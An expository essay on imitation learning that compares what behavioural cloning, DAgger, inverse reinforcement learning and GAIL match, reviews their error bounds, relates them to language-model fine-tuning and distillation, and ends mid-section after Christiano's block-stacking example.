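# Which Statistics of Human Behaviour an Imitator Is Made to Match, and Why It Matters

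## What can be matched: actions, visited situations and reward features

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to behave like a demonstrator, usually a person, from recordings of what the demonstrator did. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. The standard example is driving. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down how a driver trades off speed, following distance, lane and pedestrians. Developers of language models use the same idea when they train a chatbot on good answers that people, or a stronger model, have written.

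Many systems could reproduce a recording of human behaviour and still act differently from one another in situations the recording doesn't contain. Whoever trains an imitator therefore has to define "behave like the human" as a number that training can raise or lower. The number could measure how closely the imitator matches the human's action in each situation, the time the human spends in each situation, or averages such as speed and collision rate. A perfect copy would match all of these, but real copies are imperfect, so the choice of number helps determine which imperfect copy training produces and how it acts in situations unlike those recorded.

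### Terms and formulas

Most of the field describes behaviour with a Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a situation, or *state*, $s$, and picks an *action* $a$. The *transition law* $P(s' \mid s,a)$ gives the probability that the next situation is $s'$. Ice changes the transition law, because the same turn of the steering wheel takes the car somewhere else. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each situation. The demonstrator's policy is $\pi_E$ and the imitator's is $\pi$. A *reward function* $r(s,a)$ scores how good action $a$ is in situation $s$. Here it stands for the demonstrator's intent, and the imitator never sees it.

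The *action distribution* $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in a given situation $s$. It does not measure how often each situation comes up.

For that one needs the *state visitation distribution*, the share of its time that a policy spends in each situation. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, average it over an episode of $T$ steps:

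$$d_\pi(s) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

Counting situation-action pairs instead of situations gives the *occupancy measure*, $\rho_\pi(s,a) = d_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) uses a version for endless episodes, replacing the average with a sum that weights step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, for some discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. Both versions depend on the transition law as well as the policy, because the situations a policy reaches depend on where its actions lead.

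Ho and Ermon also use an older result that only one policy goes with each occupancy measure. To get the policy back, divide: $\pi(a \mid s) = \rho(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \rho(s,a')$. That sounds as if matching the occupancy measure settles everything. But in a situation that the demonstrator never reaches, the fraction is zero over zero, and the match leaves the imitator's conduct there completely open. (Dropping the actions and matching $d_\pi$ alone is weaker still. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) warns that it does not in general produce similar behaviour: two people can both spend all day on the same road, one walking and one asleep.)

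A *feature moment* is coarser. Choose some measurable properties $\phi(s,a)$ and average them over the policy's own behaviour:

$$\mu(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

Abbeel and Ng, who use discounted sums of features, suggest driving features such as whether the car has just collided with another and whether it is in the middle lane. Matching feature moments is appealing because, if the demonstrator's reward is a weighted sum of the features, $r = w \cdot \phi$, then a policy's average reward is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$. An imitator with the demonstrator's feature moments therefore earns the same average reward as the demonstrator, even if the weights $w$ are unknown.

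If the transition law and starting point are fixed, an imitator that matches the demonstrator's actions in every situation the demonstrator visits also has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same feature moments. However, equal feature moments do not imply equal occupancy measures, and even a small difference in actions can lead to a large difference in occupancy.

### A courier on a road

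Suppose a human courier walks along a road for 10 steps at a speed of 1.0 and never leaves it. A learner trained on a recording of this walk copies the human with probability 0.95 at each step on the road, and slips off with probability 0.05. It has no data from off the road, and in this example it stays there once it slips off.

On the situations in the recording, which are all on the road, this learner's actions differ from the human's 5% of the time. Now let it walk. Its chance of still being on the road at step $t$ is $0.95^{t-1}$, so the share of its steps off the road is

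$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10}\left(1 - 0.95^{\,t-1}\right) \approx 0.197.$$

The imitator spends 19.7% of its time somewhere the human never went. At the same 5% slip rate, it would spend 80% of a 100-step run off the road. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, use a similar problem called CLIFF, in which a single wrong action traps the learner in a bad state for the rest of the episode. They argue that comparing the learner's own journeys with the demonstrator's is better at exposing failures than comparing actions alone, because it picks up differences in which states each one visits.

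Another learner trains to match the human's average speed. It spends half its steps off the road at speed 1.5 and the other half on the road at 0.5. Its average speed is 1.0, which exactly matches the human's.

This second learner is as good as the human if the sender cares only about distance covered, but worse than the learner that slips if the sender wants the parcel kept out of the mud. Adding a feature for being on the road would distinguish it from the human (1.0 for the human, 0.5 for the learner), as would adding the square of the speed (1.0 against 1.25). Ho and Ermon object more generally that, unless the features can express the true objective, matching or beating the demonstrator's scores on them does not guarantee that the learner acts like the demonstrator.

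### Measuring the mismatch

Since no learner matches exactly, training needs a measure of how far off it is. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and it is lopsided. With $p$ for the demonstrator's distribution and $q$ for the learner's,

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}, \qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

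Forward KL weights each outcome by how often the demonstrator produces it, so it heavily penalizes a learner for missing something the demonstrator does. Reverse KL uses the learner's frequencies instead, which heavily penalizes the learner for doing something the demonstrator would not.

Suppose a driver heading for a tree swerves left 49.5% of the time, swerves right 49.5% and carries straight on 1%. One learner chooses left, right and straight with equal probability, so it hits the tree a third of the time. Another goes left 98% of the time, right 1% and straight 1%. Forward KL (in natural logarithms) is 0.36 for the first learner and 1.59 for the second, so minimising it would select the learner that hits the tree far more often. Reverse KL is 0.91 for the first and 0.63 for the second, so minimising it would select the learner that nearly always swerves left.

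Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, gives a starker version, in which a KL-trained learner sees half left swerves and half right swerves, settles on the middle, and drives straight into the tree. This happens only if the learner cannot represent two separate peaks. A learner that could represent both swerves would have zero divergence under both forward and reverse KL. But the limitation is common in control, where the policy's actions often follow a single bell curve, as *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) notes. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, found that standard methods often blend distinct behaviours, and recommended reverse KL for that reason.

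The learner and the demonstrator can be compared in situations that the demonstrator reached (an *off-policy* comparison) or in situations that the learner reached by its own actions (an *on-policy* comparison). For the courier who slips, the off-policy disagreement is 5%. If the human would step straight back onto the road whenever he found himself off it, the learner also disagrees with him at every step it spends off the road, and the on-policy disagreement is 23.8%.

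That higher number is less misleading but harder to get. Off-policy comparison needs only the recordings. Getting the higher number requires letting the learner act, in the world or in a simulator, to see which situations it reaches, and then asking the human what he would have done in them.

### What the main methods match

*Behavioural cloning* treats imitation as ordinary supervised learning: given a recorded situation, predict the recorded action. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, write its objective as

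$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\pi_E}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_E(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big],$$

which is the forward KL between action distributions, off-policy. The learner's own visitation distribution $d_\pi$ appears nowhere in it. A slip that the learner could recover from in one step and a slip that ruins the whole journey therefore cost the same in training, although Ross and colleagues do bound how bad the consequences can get. Their remedy, DAgger (for Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act, asks the demonstrator for the right action in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains. It still matches actions, now including actions in the places where the learner goes wrong.

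*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward from behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning trains a policy to collect as much of a given reward as possible. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm uses IRL to match the demonstrator's feature moments. It starts with an arbitrary policy and finds the feature weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy so far by the widest margin. It then trains a new policy to do as well as possible under those weights, and repeats both steps until no weights give the demonstrator more than a tiny lead. By then, some mixture of the policies has nearly the same feature moments as the demonstrator. Abbeel and Ng stress that the weights the algorithm finds need not be the true ones.

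Many policies can match the same feature moments. *Maximum causal entropy IRL* chooses the one among them that acts most randomly. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives the method step by step. The statistics IRL matches depend on which rewards it may consider. If it may consider only weighted sums of features, it matches the feature moments. Ho and Ermon proved that if it may consider any function of situation and action, with no penalty on complicated functions, then training a policy on the inferred reward reproduces the whole occupancy measure.

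*Adversarial imitation* matches the occupancy measure directly. In GAIL, Ho and Ermon's method, a classifier is trained to tell the demonstrator's situation-action pairs from the learner's, alternating with reinforcement learning that trains the learner to produce pairs the classifier labels as the demonstrator's. With an ideal classifier, this reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is symmetric and compares each distribution with the average of both. The approach is fairly close to IRL. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* reads the reward step in Abbeel and Ng's loop as a classifier too, one that separates the human from every strategy tried so far.

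Ho and Ermon designed GAIL to penalise differences in occupancy smoothly rather than require an exact match. A finite recording of a large environment has zero occupancy almost everywhere, mostly because the recording is short, and a learner that matched it exactly could never visit any of those places. Once the classifier can no longer distinguish the learner's pairs from the recorded ones, it outputs one half for every pair, so GAIL ends with a policy but no reward function, as *f-IRL* (2020) observes.

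### The same terms for language models

Generating text with a language model is a decision process, because the model produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input used to choose the next.

| In control | In a language model |
|---|---|
| Situation | The prompt plus the text so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Transition law | Append the token; where there is a tool or a user, also whatever comes back |
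| Policy | The model's next-token probabilities |
| Occupancy measure | How often each pair of preceding text and next token occurs in the model's own writing |
| Feature moment | An average over its responses, such as length or a helpfulness score |

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to predict each token of a demonstrated answer, is a form of behavioural cloning. It is also closely related to IRL. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for text generation under certain conditions, the SFT objective coincides with that of a particular IRL method. Like the courier after a slip, a student model that produces a wrong token early on has to continue from a text that its teacher would not have written.

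*On-policy distillation* is the counterpart of DAgger. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023), the student writes an answer, the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every point in that answer, and training pulls the student's probabilities towards them. The general method sets the divergence and the share of student-written text separately, so either direction of KL can be used with either kind of text. The direction determines whose text is used only for KL between whole answers, because forward KL is then a sum of token-by-token terms on the teacher's text and reverse KL is a sum of such terms on the student's.

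One can also treat the entire response as a single action and compare only some of its properties. Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, score each response on helpfulness, harmlessness, length and five topic proportions. Their classifier also receives the squares and pairwise products of these eight scores, so it would detect an imitator that matches only the averages, but not differences in properties the scores don't measure.

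### What preserving intent outside the data means

Suppose the demonstrator acted to obtain some reward $r$. An imitator preserves that intent outside the data to the extent that it still obtains high reward under $r$ in situations missing from the recordings, or when the transition law has changed from $P$ to some new $P'$. This differs from doing what the demonstrator would have done. For example, a courier who panics in a flood still wants the parcel delivered, so an imitator that stayed calm would serve him better than one that copied his panic.

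Even a perfect match on any of these criteria does not determine how an imitator will act in situations the human never visited. Suppose two imitators both walk the road at speed 1.0 and never slip, so their action distributions on the road, occupancy measures and feature moments all equal the human's. They differ only off the road, where one would step back onto it and the other would carry on through the field. Recordings made without wind cannot distinguish them, because neither the human nor the imitators ever leave the road. But if wind blows a walker off the road with probability 0.1 at each step on it, then over 10 steps the imitator that steps back spends about 8% of its time in the field and the other about 35%.

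Recovering a reward is attractive because it can still apply when conditions change. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that even a slight change in the noise of the transition law can make a learned policy unusable while the reward function remains valid. A system that had the courier's reward could therefore work out for itself what to do in wind. But it would need the right reward, and Gleave and Toyer point out that the many rewards consistent with a demonstration may disagree only in states that the demonstrator never visited. "One point for each step on the road" and "one point for each step forward, on any ground" both explain the courier's walk perfectly, but the second sends the imitator on through the field.

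## What theorems guarantee where the demonstrations were made

This section is about how much reward an imitator loses by matching one statistic rather than another. For now, we assume that the transition law, the places where journeys start, and what the human wants are the same as when the human gave the demonstrations.

Since only one policy goes with each occupancy measure, a perfect match of either actions or occupancy earns the demonstrator's reward, whatever that reward is. Not every set of non-negative numbers $\rho(s,a)$ is an occupancy measure, though. The numbers must balance, meaning that the weight on each situation equals the chance of starting there plus the discounted weight that flows in from elsewhere:

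$$\sum_a \rho(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a} P(s \mid s',a)\,\rho(s',a).$$

Here $p_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$.

Ho and Ermon use this description to show that IRL, when allowed to consider every possible reward function, recovers a set of Lagrange multipliers, one for each constraint $\rho(s,a) = \rho_E(s,a)$. These multipliers steer a policy towards the demonstrator's behaviour by penalising departures from the demonstrator's occupancy, but they need not correspond to anything the demonstrator cares about.

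Real imitators fall short of a perfect match because they make errors, cannot represent the demonstrator's policy, or learned from a list of features that omits something important.

### Matching feature moments

An exact match of feature moments preserves any reward of the form $r = w \cdot \phi$. Abbeel and Ng also bound the loss when the match is only approximate. They take $k$ features, each between 0 and 1, and weights whose sizes add up to at most 1. If the imitator's feature moments lie within distance $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the difference in total discounted reward:

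$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu(\pi_E)| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu(\pi_E)\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon.$$

Under this bound, the imitator can do at most $\varepsilon$ worse or $\varepsilon$ better than the human.

The number of demonstrations this takes depends on the number of features and not on the number of situations. Abbeel and Ng prove that

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

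demonstrations are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's reward with probability $1-\delta$. With five features and $\gamma = 0.9$, total reward can be at most 10. To lose no more than 1 of that, with 95% confidence, about 5,300 demonstrations suffice, whether the environment has a hundred situations or a billion.

All of this depends on which features are listed. Suppose a driver's reward at each step is 0.5 times progress, plus 0.1 times being in the middle lane, plus 0.4 times leaving room for cyclists. The engineer lists progress and lane position but omits room for cyclists. The driver averages 0.8 on progress, 0.6 on lane position and 1.0 on room for cyclists, and so earns 0.86 per step. An imitator that averages 0.8 on progress, 0.6 on lane position and 0 on room for cyclists matches the listed moments perfectly but earns only 0.46.

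Abbeel and Ng's theory covers this case. They show that if the features miss part of the reward, the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest value the missing part can take. This is reassuring when the missing part is small, but here the missing part can be as large as 0.4, and the imitator loses the whole 0.4. The training figures would not reveal this loss, because the measured mismatch is zero.

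An engineer could keep adding features until there was one for every situation-action pair. Nothing would then be missing, and feature matching would become occupancy matching. But $k$ would be enormous, and the number of demonstrations in the formula grows slightly faster than $k$.

### How a cloner's errors add up

Behavioural cloning needs no list of features, but small errors can greatly increase its total loss. Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, and each step incurs a loss between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the cloner would choose a different action in the situation the demonstrator reaches at step $t$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over $T$ steps.

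Until they first disagree, the cloner and the demonstrator travel the same way, so the chance that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. Now assume the worst, which is that every step from then on costs the cloner 1 more than it would have cost the demonstrator. Then

$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t \;=\; T^2\varepsilon.$$

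One factor of $T$ is the number of steps at which the imitator can make a mistake, and the other is the number of steps over which a mistake can keep hurting performance. Both factors apply to the courier who can't get back onto the road.

Ross and colleagues point out that the growth with $T^2$ is real, not an artifact of the proof. They quote a formula from earlier work on predicting sequences, in which a program that is given the correct previous item gets the next one wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. When the program has to use its own predictions instead, an error carries forward until another error cancels it. At an error rate of 1%, the formula gives 0.52 expected mistakes in a sequence of 10 and 1.86 in a sequence of 20, so doubling the length multiplies the mistakes by about three and a half. Over 100 items it gives about 29 expected mistakes, compared with one for a program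 that is always given the correct previous item.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

DAgger instead measures $\varepsilon$, the rate at which the learner disagrees with the demonstrator, in the situations the learner itself reaches. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$.

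In the proof, the learner drives for the first $t$ steps and the demonstrator drives the rest of the way. Moving the handover one step later changes one decision, which raises the cost only if the two would have chosen differently, and then by at most $u$. If the demonstrator drives the whole way at first, the learner drives the whole way after $T$ such moves, and the total increase in cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$.

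If the demonstrator can correct any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows in proportion to $T$. If mistakes are irreversible, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is then no better than the cloner's.

The remaining problem is to make $\varepsilon$ small, which looks circular because every change to the policy changes the situations it reaches. Ross and colleagues treat each round of driving and correction as a round of online learning, where the aim is to do nearly as well on average as the best fixed choice in hindsight. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $T$, at least one of DAgger's policies disagrees with the demonstrator on its own journeys only slightly more than the best single policy would have across all the rounds.

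The guarantee is weak if no policy the learner can represent copies the human both on the road and in the ditch, because even the "best single policy" may then not be very good.

### What the learner compares, and what it costs

In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy and colleagues fit these methods into one scheme. They start from the *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. The gap between the demonstrator's total reward and the learner's can then be written exactly in three ways:

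- as the difference between the rewards along the demonstrator's journeys and along the learner's;
- as a sum over the situations the demonstrator reaches, comparing the value of his action with the value of the learner's, on the assumption that the learner carries on from there;
- as a sum over the situations the learner reaches, making the same comparison on the assumption that the demonstrator carries on.

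The learner doesn't know the reward, so in each case it guards against the worst function in some set of candidates. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest average mismatch per step that remains after rescaling the candidates to a common range. A reward is at most 1 per step, but an action value includes the whole future and can reach $T$. Undoing the rescaling for action values therefore multiplies the mismatch by up to an extra factor of $T$, which makes the bound quadratic.

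| What the learner matches | What it needs | Worst-case loss, up to a constant | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward moments | Recordings and trial runs | $\varepsilon T$ | Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, GAIL |
| Off-policy action values | Recordings only | $\varepsilon T^2$ | Behavioural cloning |
| On-policy action values | Trial runs and a demonstrator who answers questions | $\varepsilon u T$ | DAgger |

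Reward moments are feature moments that use every candidate reward as a feature. Swamy and colleagues also prove that no analysis could improve the bounds for reward moments or off-policy values in general.

The example for both is CLIFF, a task in which a wrong action can't be undone. With 100 steps and an allowed mismatch of 0.001, a learner that matches off-policy values could have a 10% chance of falling on the first step. In the demonstrator's situations, that is an error of 0.1 at one step out of 100, or 0.001 on average. But a learner that falls loses the reward for the rest of the journey, so the average loss is 10 out of a possible 100. Reward matching would detect this learner, because 10% of its journeys would be spent at the bottom of the cliff. With the same mismatch, reward matching allows only a 0.1% chance of falling and an average loss of 0.1.

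Swamy and colleagues call the $u$ in the table *moment recoverability*. It generalizes the quantity in the DAgger proof. It is the largest difference, over all situations, actions and candidate value functions, between the value of an action and the average value of what the demonstrator would do. It therefore depends on what the learner compares as well as on the task and the demonstrator.

In LOOP, the recoverable task, the aim is to spend time in one particular state. The learner can wander into another state that the recordings never show and keep making errors there. A demonstrator who always heads for the right state would undo any such mistake at once, so $u$ is 1 and a few corrections are valuable. In CLIFF, $u$ is about $T$ because even the demonstrator can't climb back up after a fall, so asking him what to do at the bottom teaches the learner nothing useful.

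Reward matching doesn't fully avoid this problem. Swamy and colleagues show that in unrecoverable tasks, taking wrong actions at a rate $\kappa$ in even a single situation can produce a loss on the order of $\kappa T^2$. A learner can still keep its loss to $\varepsilon T$, but only by making its wrong actions rarer as the task gets longer, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to do that.

Reward matching gets a better bound than DAgger without querying the demonstrator, but it requires a harder search. In a tree with three branches at each of 20 steps, a learner matching action values makes 20 separate choices among three branches, while a learner matching reward moments may have to search among about 3.5 billion whole routes.

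### When cloning escapes the penalty

For years these bounds made cloning look inferior. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that much of this disadvantage comes from how the theory measured the cloner's error. The older analysis counts wrong actions, but in practice most cloners minimise the *log loss*, the sum of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ over the recorded actions.

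The transition law contributes the same factor to the probability of a recorded journey under every policy. Minimising the log loss therefore picks the policy that makes the recorded journeys, taken whole, most probable. Standard theory for this kind of estimate measures its error by the squared Hellinger distance. For two distributions over journeys $\tau$, that is

$$D_H^2(p,q) = \sum_\tau \left(\sqrt{p(\tau)} - \sqrt{q(\tau)}\right)^2,$$

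which is 0 when they are identical and 2 when they don't overlap. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies that includes the demonstrator's own. After $n$ recorded journeys, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length of the journey doesn't appear. To turn this into a statement about reward, Foster and colleagues look at the chance that the learner and a deterministic demonstrator disagree *at any point* in a journey. That chance is the same on the demonstrator's journeys as on the learner's, because the two coincide until the first disagreement. It is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance, and a disagreement can't cost more than $R$, the most reward that one journey can hold. So

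$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \;\le\; 4R\,D_H^2 \;\le\; \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ is the expected total reward and the last step allows a little slack. With 12 million candidate policies and 1,600 demonstrations, the learner loses at most a tenth of $R$, with 95% confidence, whether the journey takes 10 steps or 10,000.

This doesn't contradict the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound, which is derived from the average error per step. That derivation has to allow for each error falling in a different journey, which makes the chance of at least one error in a journey as high as $T\varepsilon$. Foster and colleagues bound that chance directly, and so avoid one factor of $T$.

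Their result has conditions, some of them demanding. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = T$ and the loss grows in proportion to $T$, which is about what DAgger achieves in a recoverable task. If the learner uses a separate policy for each step instead of a single one, $\log|\Pi|$ also grows with $T$, so the quadratic penalty returns and DAgger regains its advantage in recoverable tasks. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the loss may shrink only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. Foster and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this slower rate in general, even by asking the demonstrator questions.

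Actions also have to be discrete enough for the learner to get them exactly right. A learner's steering angle is nearly always slightly off, so it disagrees with the demonstrator from the first step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in smooth and stable systems, if both the demonstrator's policy and the learner's are simple. Cloning avoids this if the demonstrations are spread out enough, so a driver who wobbles and corrects may be a better teacher than a perfectly steady one. Rounding actions to a fixed set of values makes them discrete, but *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that offline learners still can't in general do better than $T$ times the sum of the sampling error and the rounding error.

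Noise in the demonstrations can be even worse. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) constructs tasks in which the number of demonstrations any offline learner needs grows at least as fast as $1/(1-\eta)^{T+1}$, where $\eta$ is the corruption rate. At 10% corruption, raising $T$ from 20 to 50 steps multiplies this lower bound by about 24. The paper recommends on-policy distillation for such cases.

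Foster and colleagues show that interaction can't beat log-loss cloning on every task, for learners that use one policy throughout and can represent the demonstrator's, but they also construct tasks where it helps enormously. In one of these, the demonstrator opens with a random move drawn from an elaborate distribution, and the second move can make up for a bad opening. Cloning requires learning the elaborate opening, which takes a lot of data, whereas a learner using DAgger can open badly, query the demonstrator for the next move, and learn the simple correction.

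This matters for intent because the cloner in that example uses up its demonstrations on a detail that a learner can get wrong without losing any reward. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves a related lower bound for every offline method, in tasks only two steps long. The learner has only two candidate value functions to choose between, but the tasks are hard because there are so many ways to act well, with the number of possible demonstrator policies exponential in the number of situations.

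### When matching visits goes wrong

The bounds for reward moments assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's true averages. In practice it has only a finite set of recordings, whose averages differ from the true ones by chance. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2022) gives a two-state example in which a learner that matches the recordings too closely does worse than plain behavioural cloning.

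The demonstrator always takes the green action, which leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, though a red action is also available. From the second step on, nobody can leave the state they are in. State 1 gives a reward of 1 per step and state 2 gives none. Suppose that episodes start in either state equally often, and that taking red in state 2 always keeps the learner there.

Out of 100 recorded journeys, 55 end up in state 2, an ordinary fluctuation of one standard deviation from the expected 50. This doesn't affect the cloner. The recordings include green in both states, so it takes green in both and gets the same reward as the demonstrator.

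In the demonstrations, 55% of the later steps happen by chance to be in state 2, and the occupancy matcher is trained to reproduce that figure. Green alone would give it 50%. It can reach exactly 55% by taking red, which the human never took in the demonstrations, one time in five when it starts in state 2. This creates a mismatch in actions at the first step but removes a mismatch in states at every later step, so it improves the overall match in a long journey. Over 100 steps, the matcher's expected reward is about 44.6, a tenth less than the demonstrator's 49.5.

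In general, the accidental imbalance is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ and lasts for the rest of the journey, so naive matching can lose on the order of $T/\sqrt{n}$. In the same setting, with a separate rule for each step and a fixed number of states, cloning can lose on the order of $T^2/n$. Ignoring constants, occupancy matching has the better guarantee until there are about $T^2$ demonstrations per state, after which cloning does.

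The bad case for cloning has many states, some of which are missing from the recordings. In those states, the cloner has no data on which action to take. An occupancy matcher picks the right action because its objective favours returning to states the demonstrator was recorded visiting.

Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues combine the two. They train a cloner on half the recordings and run it many times in a simulator, counting each run only until the cloner leaves the states where it predicts the demonstrator's action well. Averaging over these runs reduces the effect of chance. For the remaining stretches they use the other half of the recordings directly, and the learner then matches the combined estimate. In tasks with a small number of states, the worst-case loss falls to the order of $T^{3/2}/n$ or $T/\sqrt{n}$, whichever is smaller, up to logarithmic factors. The method needs a simulator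 or an environment where it is safe to practise.

### When no available policy is the demonstrator's

Foster and colleagues' main guarantee requires that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy. This is often false. For example, a small language model may be unable to reproduce its teacher. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask whether the learner at least finds the best policy it can represent.

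Minimising log loss may not select the best available policy. Suppose one policy copies the demonstrator perfectly in 999 journeys out of 1,000, but gives zero probability to what he does in the remaining one. Another guesses at random at every step. If the rare journey is recorded even once, the first policy's loss is infinite and the random policy scores better. This is an extreme case of how the forward KL penalises omissions. Rohatgi and colleagues show that even without any zero probabilities, log loss can choose a policy whose squared Hellinger distance from the demonstrator is about $T$ times that of the best one available.

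They trace this to adding up losses step by step. Any method that does so can have an error of order $T$ times that of the best available policy, however much data it has, although their proof uses a case where the best policy's error is only $2^{-T}$. Another estimator, which compares the probabilities that pairs of policies assign to whole trajectories, keeps the factor constant using the same recordings, so the recordings contain enough information. But this comparison is impractical to compute for large models. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can come close to a constant factor in general, even for fairly simple models of text.

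Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, find much the same tension when the learner matches occupancy. If the learner knows the transition law, it can choose the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the demonstrator's. Its loss is then at most $3/(1-\gamma)$ times the smallest distance that any available policy achieves, plus a sampling error, so the loss grows at most in proportion to the effective length of the task. But finding that policy requires comparing every pair of candidates, which is infeasible for neural networks. Without further assumptions, some tasks also require a number of queries exponential in $T$, even if the learner can ask how good each action would be if the demonstrator took over afterwards.

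Espinosa-Dice and colleagues also assume that, in the demonstrator's situations, the learner's policies can improve on its current behaviour nearly as much as any choice of actions could, whichever candidate reward is the true one. The loss caused by their algorithm's limited policy class then grows in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$, and further practice can reduce the other errors. The learner doesn't need to be able to take the demonstrator's actions, as long as it can take others that are about as good.

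## What to copy when the imitator cannot act as the human does

Whether a limited learner learns good substitutes for the demonstrator's actions depends on what it is trained to match, and some common choices result in much worse actions. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, gives a small example in Arbital's *Against mimicry*.

A human shows a robot how to stack blocks. In 95% of trials he stacks them in about 3 seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses when he adds the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the human's failures.

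The human presumably wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which he never does himself. But Arbital points out that under many natural definitions of the "best" imitation, the robot should fail every time.

### Scoring the robot

Suppose each trial ends in a fast stack, a slow stack or a collapse. The robot produces a slow stack with probability $q$ and a collapse with probability $1-q$. The human never stacks slowly, so the reverse KL divergence contains the term $q \ln (q/0)$, which is infinite for any $q$ above zero. At $q = 0$ only the collapse term remains, and the divergence is $\ln(1/0.05) = \ln 20$, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Minimising reverse KL therefore gives a robot that always fails.

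The human usually stacks fast and the robot never does, so forward KL is infinite for every robot and can't rank them. It can be finite if the robot is able to attempt the human's fast movement, which works one time in 100 and otherwise brings down the pile. The best robot under forward KL then attempts the fast movement in every trial and fails in 99% of them, with a divergence of about 4.2 nats. Stacking slowly would only take probability away from things the human does.

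Another approach is to make the robot hard to tell from the human. Suppose a judge sees one trial, equally likely to come from the robot or the human, and has to guess which produced it. The table compares three robots.

| Robot | Chance that it and the human get the same outcome | Reverse KL (nats) | Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) | Best judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 5% | 3.0 | 0.593 | 97.5% |
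| Stacks slowly 95% of the time | 0.25% | infinite | 0.658 | 97.5% |
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | infinite | 0.693 | 100% |

Christiano claims that the robot is hardest to distinguish from the human when it always fails. This is right for the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which underlies GAIL. If only the judge's number of correct guesses matters, always failing merely ties with stacking the blocks slowly in up to 95% of attempts. That result is slightly weaker than Christiano's claim, but the robot still gains nothing by stacking the blocks.

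All these measures go wrong because they compare the probabilities of outcomes without accounting for how similar the outcomes are. By these measures, a slow stack differs from a fast stack as much as a collapsed pile does. If the recordings showed only whether the blocks ended up stacked, the robot that stacks slowly 95% of the time would be a perfect match.

### Matching averages instead

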